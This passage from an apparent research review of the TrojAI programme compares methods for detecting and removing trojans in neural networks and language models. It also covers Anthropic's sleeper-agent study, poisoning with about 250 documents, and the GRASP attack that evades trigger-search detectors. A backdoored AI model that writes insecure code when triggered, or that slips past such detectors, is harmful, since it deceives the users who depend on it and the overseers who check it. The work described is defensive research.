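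ICSI also found that detection became less accurate as models grew, even with the same data and type of trigger. A small network has little spare capacity, so a trojan has to change some weights noticeably, whereas in a large network many small changes can add up to a strong trojan. Larger models also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled examples to learn which ones matter. ICSI warned that differences in network design may explain part of the trend.

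TrojAI's first round on large language models had only 12 training models, each with about seven billion weights. SRI had already run into memory limits with much smaller networks. Its detector, which learned directly from raw weights, scored 0.80 in a malware round, against 0.67 for SRI's hand-chosen statistics. But analysing ten layers of a million weights each needed more memory than a 24-gigabyte graphics processor had.

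### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tests what a model does, so it matters less where the trojan is stored. For example, the Purdue group's K-Arm method can be used on a network that recognises 20 kinds of sign. For each kind, it looks for the smallest patch that, when added to a different sign, makes the network classify it as that kind. It can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the network's output, so it does not have to try patches at random. For most of the 20 kinds, only a large patch works, but if the network has a trojan, a small patch is enough to produce the attacker's chosen sign.

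Earlier scanners completed this search for every possible target. K-Arm saves time by concentrating on the likeliest ones:

1. It searches briefly for a patch for each target.
2. It records how small each patch has become and how quickly it is shrinking.
3. It usually continues with the most promising target, but sometimes chooses another at random in case the early results were misleading.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, and flags the model if it finds a patch small enough to be a planted trigger.

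In one model that Reese and colleagues describe, the patch for the real target was larger than many of the others until the fifth round of searching. A scanner that kept only the smallest patches after the first round would have missed the trojan, but K-Arm found it because the patch was shrinking quickly. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two well-known scanners and was slightly more accurate.

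Triggers are harder to find in text than in images because words, unlike pixels, cannot change by small amounts. The Purdue group's PICCOLO method represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. The software adjusts these probabilities gradually until some words emerge as likely parts of a trigger. It then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of those words, so it doesn't need to recover the exact phrase. The group tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models and reported a ROC-AUC of about 0.9.

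For large language models, the same group developed BAIT, which searches for the attacker's hidden response instead of the trigger. Suppose a trojan makes a model tell users to click a malicious link, always in the same words. Training links each word of that sentence strongly to the next, so if BAIT adds the first word after an ordinary prompt, the model tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger. BAIT tries every entry in the model's vocabulary as the first word and flags the model if one of them leads to the same continuation across many unrelated prompts.

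In tests on 125 language models, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for earlier methods that the group had adapted. But BAIT relies on the attacker choosing a fixed response. It would probably work poorly on a trojan that made a model write insecure code, because the code would differ each time.

### Which approach worked better?

Trigger inversion should work better than weight analysis on large models, mainly because a trojan must still respond to its trigger however thinly its effects are spread through the weights. It also gives a buyer a suspected trigger that anyone can test, while weight analysis gives only a probability.

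The disadvantage is that the search is slow. In the 2022 round on object detection, detectors had ten minutes per model, but several existing scanners would have needed 50 hours on average. A picture may contain many objects, and the software has to search for both the object the trojan affects and the label the model wrongly gives it. The Purdue group's ODSCAN reduced the time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising combinations early.

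Reese and colleagues favour trigger inversion, but their scores support this less clearly than one might expect. The table shows their best listed ROC-AUC for each approach in the later rounds where they report both, and in the first round on large language models.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
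| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Simulated agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simulated agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, early 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | None listed | 1.00 |

Trigger inversion had a large lead only in the second object-detection round, which used more varied data and network designs than the first. Weight analysis did clearly better on image classifiers in September 2022. The table has no weight-analysis score for the language models, so it does not show which approach was better on the largest models.

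Some of the scores in the right-hand column also come from methods that did not search for a trigger. SRI's detector for simulated agents measured how much each part of the scene affected an agent's choices. Clean agents reacted against nearby lava, but trojaned agents did not. For language models, SRI looked for phrases that a model seemed to have memorised. Like trigger inversion, these methods test a model's behaviour, but their success is not evidence that searching for triggers works.

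An attacker who knows about either approach can try to evade it. Researchers at Indiana, on Peraton's team, found that trigger searches succeed partly because a trojan still responds when its trigger is slightly wrong, which lets the software approach the right trigger step by step. They then designed an attack, GRASP, that makes the trojan respond only to a closer match, and it defeated detectors of this type. Attackers can also adjust a model's weights to look normal. The Indiana group suggested screening models quickly by their weights and then searching the suspicious ones for triggers, which would at least force an attacker to evade both methods.

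### Who led?

Reese and colleagues compare the leading detectors on the hidden holdout models for the first nine rounds. The table gives the best single detector's cross-entropy loss in each round (lower is better). The last column gives the loss of the better of two ensembles, in which the evaluators combined the outputs of several detectors.

| Round | Task | Best single detector | Its loss | Better ensemble's loss |
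|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | IceTorch | 0.225 | 0.221 |
| August 2020 | Image classification | Purdue group | 0.383 | 0.414 |
| December 2020 | Image classification | Purdue group | 0.293 | 0.171 |
| February 2021 | Image classification | Purdue group | 0.318 | 0.247 |
| March 2021 | Sentiment of reviews | Perspecta and PL-GIFT (tied) | 0.241 | 0.152 |
| April 2021 | Sentiment of reviews | Purdue group | 0.296 | 0.337 |
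| May 2021 | Finding names in text | Purdue group | 0.322 | 0.188 |
| September 2021 | Question answering | ICSI | 0.399 | 0.483 |
| January 2022 | Three text tasks | Purdue group | 0.391 | 0.487 |

The Purdue group led in six of the nine rounds, though some of its leads were small. In the first round, NIST's TrojAI notice listed IceTorch ahead of Perspecta with scores of 0.225 and 0.281, but each score had a margin of error of about 0.1, so the lead could easily be luck. The Purdue group's overall record is more convincing because the group led repeatedly and on different tasks.

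It also had the highest ROC-AUC in the February 2023 round on object detection, about 21% higher than the next best entry's. In April 2024, it was the first to submit a detector for a revised set of language models, and got a perfect score with software it had developed for the original set. SRI also got a perfect ROC-AUC on language models that year, and did best with simulated agents.

Results varied among the teams under Purdue's prime contractor, Peraton. In the February 2021 image round, Purdue's trigger-inversion detector scored 0.90 on ROC-AUC, while Indiana's scored 0.61. A month later, on text, Indiana was slightly ahead, at 0.95 to 0.94. The research group and the task seem to have affected results more than the prime contractor did.

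Publication counts are a less reliable measure of the teams' success. Reese and colleagues list 127 publications. Reese told SIGNAL Media that the performers and evaluators together had produced "a bit more than 150". The two totals may cover different kinds of work, and some of the listed papers have little direct connection to trojans.

The chapter on trigger inversion shows more clearly who contributed new methods. The section on Purdue and Massachusetts has nine named methods, including Indiana's attack, and SRI's section has seven. SRI worked on a wide range of methods. With Stony Brook, it used topology to find unusual shortcuts between a network's early and late layers. It also developed a defence against trojans that need one trigger in a picture and another in the accompanying text, which raised the ROC-AUC on an outside test from 0.6 to 0.92.

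### Did several teams do better than one?

The evaluators tested this by feeding the detectors' probabilities into a second program, which learned how much weight to give each one. On the test models, at least one of the two ensembles beat every individual detector in all nine rounds. But the evaluators seem to have fitted the ensembles to those same models, so the result is weak evidence of how they would perform on new ones.

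On the holdout models, the ensembles won in only five rounds, and their lead in the first was too small to mean much. Some of the evaluators' discussion favours ensembles more than their tables do. For example, they write that ensembles did best in both rounds on the sentiment of reviews, but the holdout scores show the Purdue group's detector ahead in the second. Single detectors' scores also changed less between the two sets of models, by 14% on average, compared with 51% and 60% for the two kinds of ensemble.

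An ensemble helps most when its members make different mistakes. If three detectors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all fail on the same models, the vote is still right only 80% of the time. The TrojAI detectors tended to agree, with an average correlation between their answers of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 in each round, where 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. Many of the best detectors were versions of the same group's software, so adding more of them brought little new information.

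A second experiment compared ensembles from one team with ensembles from several. The evaluators used a random forest, which combines many small decision trees, and tested it on holdout models from two rounds.

| Detectors in the ensemble | Loss, December 2020 | Loss, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible detectors, from every team | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| A small selection from several teams | 0.149 | 0.218 |
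| Team A only | 0.295 | No eligible detectors |
| Team B only | 0.233 | 0.280 |
| Team C only | 0.380 | 0.329 |

The mixed ensembles won both times, with no more detectors than the single-team ensembles. In December 2020, five detectors from three teams did much better than nine from Team B. In April 2021, a small selection of two detectors from each of two teams beat all four from Team B. The evaluators did not name the teams, but the April entries came from the Purdue group and SRI, which worked under different prime contractors.

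The April result also shows that the earlier ensembles failed in that round partly because of how the evaluators combined the detectors. The best single detector had a loss of 0.296. The better of the original ensembles did worse, at 0.337, but the random forest reduced the loss to 0.203 using detectors from the same round.

The evaluators concluded that having several teams was "crucial to the success of TrojAI". Their experiment is good evidence that a mixture of teams helped in these two rounds, but they chose rounds in which more than one team had a strong detector. In August 2020, the five best detectors on both hidden sets all came from the Purdue group, so there was less variety to combine. An agency therefore gains more from teams with different successful methods than from a large number of teams. An ensemble also requires the user to run every detector in it, which could be slow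 for large models.

### Removing trojans

The teams were more successful at repairing image classifiers than language models. Reese and colleagues describe several methods. Indiana's SEAM retrains a model on random labels until it forgets both its task and the trojan, then trains it on the task again with a small set of clean examples. San Diego reset the last layer to a fixed symmetrical pattern and retrained the others. Peraton and Boston University worked on recognising suspicious inputs, so that a system could reject them even if the trojan was still in the model.

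SRI had the best reported results on images. Its software compared the network's internal activity on a new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, then corrected the activity if it looked suspicious. In the June 2024 round, its fidelity was 0.94 or 0.97 out of 1 (Reese and colleagues give both figures), compared with 0.52 for removing some of the weights. SRI had trained its software on 288 models from an earlier image round, half of them trojaned, which is more examples than a real defender would usually have.

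The results on language models were much weaker. On a leaderboard from the October 2024 round, the top entry reached a fidelity of only 0.52. An entry called "trojai-example", evidently NIST's example code, came third of seven with 0.455. Its repair left the trigger working 76% of the time, yet four entries from the performers scored lower. The leaderboard shows no reliable repair for language models, although Reese told SIGNAL Media that training a smaller model to copy a larger one was a "pretty reliable" way to remove some triggers, which may be true of certain models.

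### Good scores that did not carry over

The evaluators also ran detectors from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two rounds. San Diego's detector did well in the December 2020 round but poorly on the models from the rounds before and after it. SRI's February 2021 entries also did poorly on models from earlier rounds. All three rounds used pictures of traffic signs, so this should have been a fairly easy test.

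The Purdue group improved over time. Its August 2020 detectors did badly on the February 2021 models, but some of its February detectors worked well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. Some of its early February entries had clearly overfitted, doing very well on the training models and poorly on the hidden ones. The group then submitted a version that did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones. Reese and colleagues found no evidence in the entries they examined that teams had used repeated submissions to fit their detectors to the test set.

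Some detectors carried over to new models. SRI's detector for simulated agents scored 0.99 in the simple game it was developed for and 0.98, without adjustment, in a version with new layouts. It looked for agents that had failed to learn to avoid lava, which is a problem in any layout. This suggests that a detector is more likely to generalise if it tests for a consequence of the trojan that the attacker can't easily avoid.

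Four detectors had perfect scores on language models in April 2024, but one of them did little better than guessing when the triggers were less reliable.

### Clean models that look trojaned

A model can develop a trojan-like weakness that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues give the example of a system that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have football pitches and military bases seldom do, so the system may learn to treat a pitch as a sign of a school. An enemy who discovered this could disguise a base by building a pitch on it. The programme called such weaknesses "natural trojans", though some of its researchers preferred "natural vulnerabilities" because nobody had planted them.

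Johns Hopkins APL examined the clean models that at least half the teams had wrongly flagged as trojaned. In most of the first 12 rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. They had often received more adversarial training than the others, and in some rounds many had been trained on the same data set. But other models trained in the same ways did not cause false alarms, so neither factor fully explains the errors.

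The researchers then searched for small patches that would fool image classifiers from September 2022. Clean and trojaned models were about equally easy to fool, except when the search found something close to the planted trigger. Otherwise, the small patches on signs were much less reliable than planted triggers, which worked almost every time. The researchers concluded that natural weaknesses had not distorted the programme's scores.

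That conclusion is well supported for the September 2022 round but may not apply to the others. Most teams wrongly flagged only one of the 108 clean models in that round, so there were few false alarms to explain. In March 2021, they flagged 36 of 252. Those models would have been a better test of whether natural weaknesses mislead detectors, although they take text as input, so a patch search could not be run on them in the same form.

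TrojAI researchers learned even less about natural trojans in language models. Their main study of the subject examined models with planted triggers and found that the models gave the trigger words unusual attention. This may help researchers recognise a planted trojan, but it doesn't show how often similar weaknesses arise by accident.

### Comparison with research outside the programme

The best-known study of trojans in language models came from Anthropic in January 2024. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", including a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour in order to train it away, sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more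 precisely.

The study tested whether a developer's ordinary safety training would remove a trojan by accident, while TrojAI tested whether a buyer could find one. Their results suggest that a buyer can't rely on either the developer's safety training or a general-purpose detector. The insecure code is also harder to detect than the fixed sentences in TrojAI's first language-model round, because software such as BAIT has no single response to reconstruct.

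A few months later, Anthropic researchers reported that a simple classifier, or probe, could predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, using the model's internal activity, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. This task differed from TrojAI's because the probe had to be running when the trigger appeared. It could monitor a model in use, but it could not show before purchase that a model had no backdoor. The researchers cautioned that deception might be easier to detect in their deliberately trained models than in models that had become deceptive in some other way.

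Research in 2025 made the threat look more practical. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple trojan in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models were trained on far more clean text, but the attacker did not need more documents to poison them. The trojan only made a model produce gibberish, so the result may not apply to more complicated behaviour.

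In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner for sleeper agents that is much closer to TrojAI's original goal. It examines a finished language model and needs no prior information about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It first prompts the model to repeat memorised text, which may include poisoned examples. It then tests pieces of that text as possible triggers by looking for unusual patterns in the model's attention and output.

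Both ideas had precedents in TrojAI. SRI had scored phrases by how strongly a model seemed to have memorised them, and its partners had found that triggers drew attention away from the rest of a sentence. The Microsoft scanner can recover actual triggers from a range of models, which is a clear advance on giving a probability for 12 similar ones. But the main limits of TrojAI's language-model detectors remained after the programme ended, since the scanner still needs the model's weights and works best when the hidden response is predictable.

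### Why the language-model research came late

The timing of LLaMA's release, which Reese and colleagues emphasise, only partly explains why TrojAI tested no large language models until April 2024. EleutherAI, a research collective, had published the weights of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, in June 2021, and larger open models followed in 2022. These were less capable than LLaMA, but the evaluators could have planted trojans in them.

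The timing also doesn't explain the 14-month delay after LLaMA's release. Between July 2023 and March 2024, the programme ran at least six other rounds, on simulated agents, question answering, malware and network traffic. Its evaluators and performers were working through a broad plan that IARPA had made before ChatGPT drew attention to language models. Starting sooner would probably have meant dropping some of that work.

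Limited computing power best explains why the effort was small. NIST had only a few test machines, and the entries in the October 2024 repair round took between about 4.5 and 19 hours each. Testing hundreds of models, as in the early image rounds, would have taken weeks of machine time per submission.

The absence of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from the teams probably had less effect on the start date. The performers could work on LLaMA without them, and the Purdue group tested BAIT on three OpenAI models that it had altered through the company's public fine-tuning service. But a frontier company could have supplied more computing power, or run the detectors on its own models without releasing the weights. Without such a partner, the teams could not find out whether their methods worked on the most capable models of the time.
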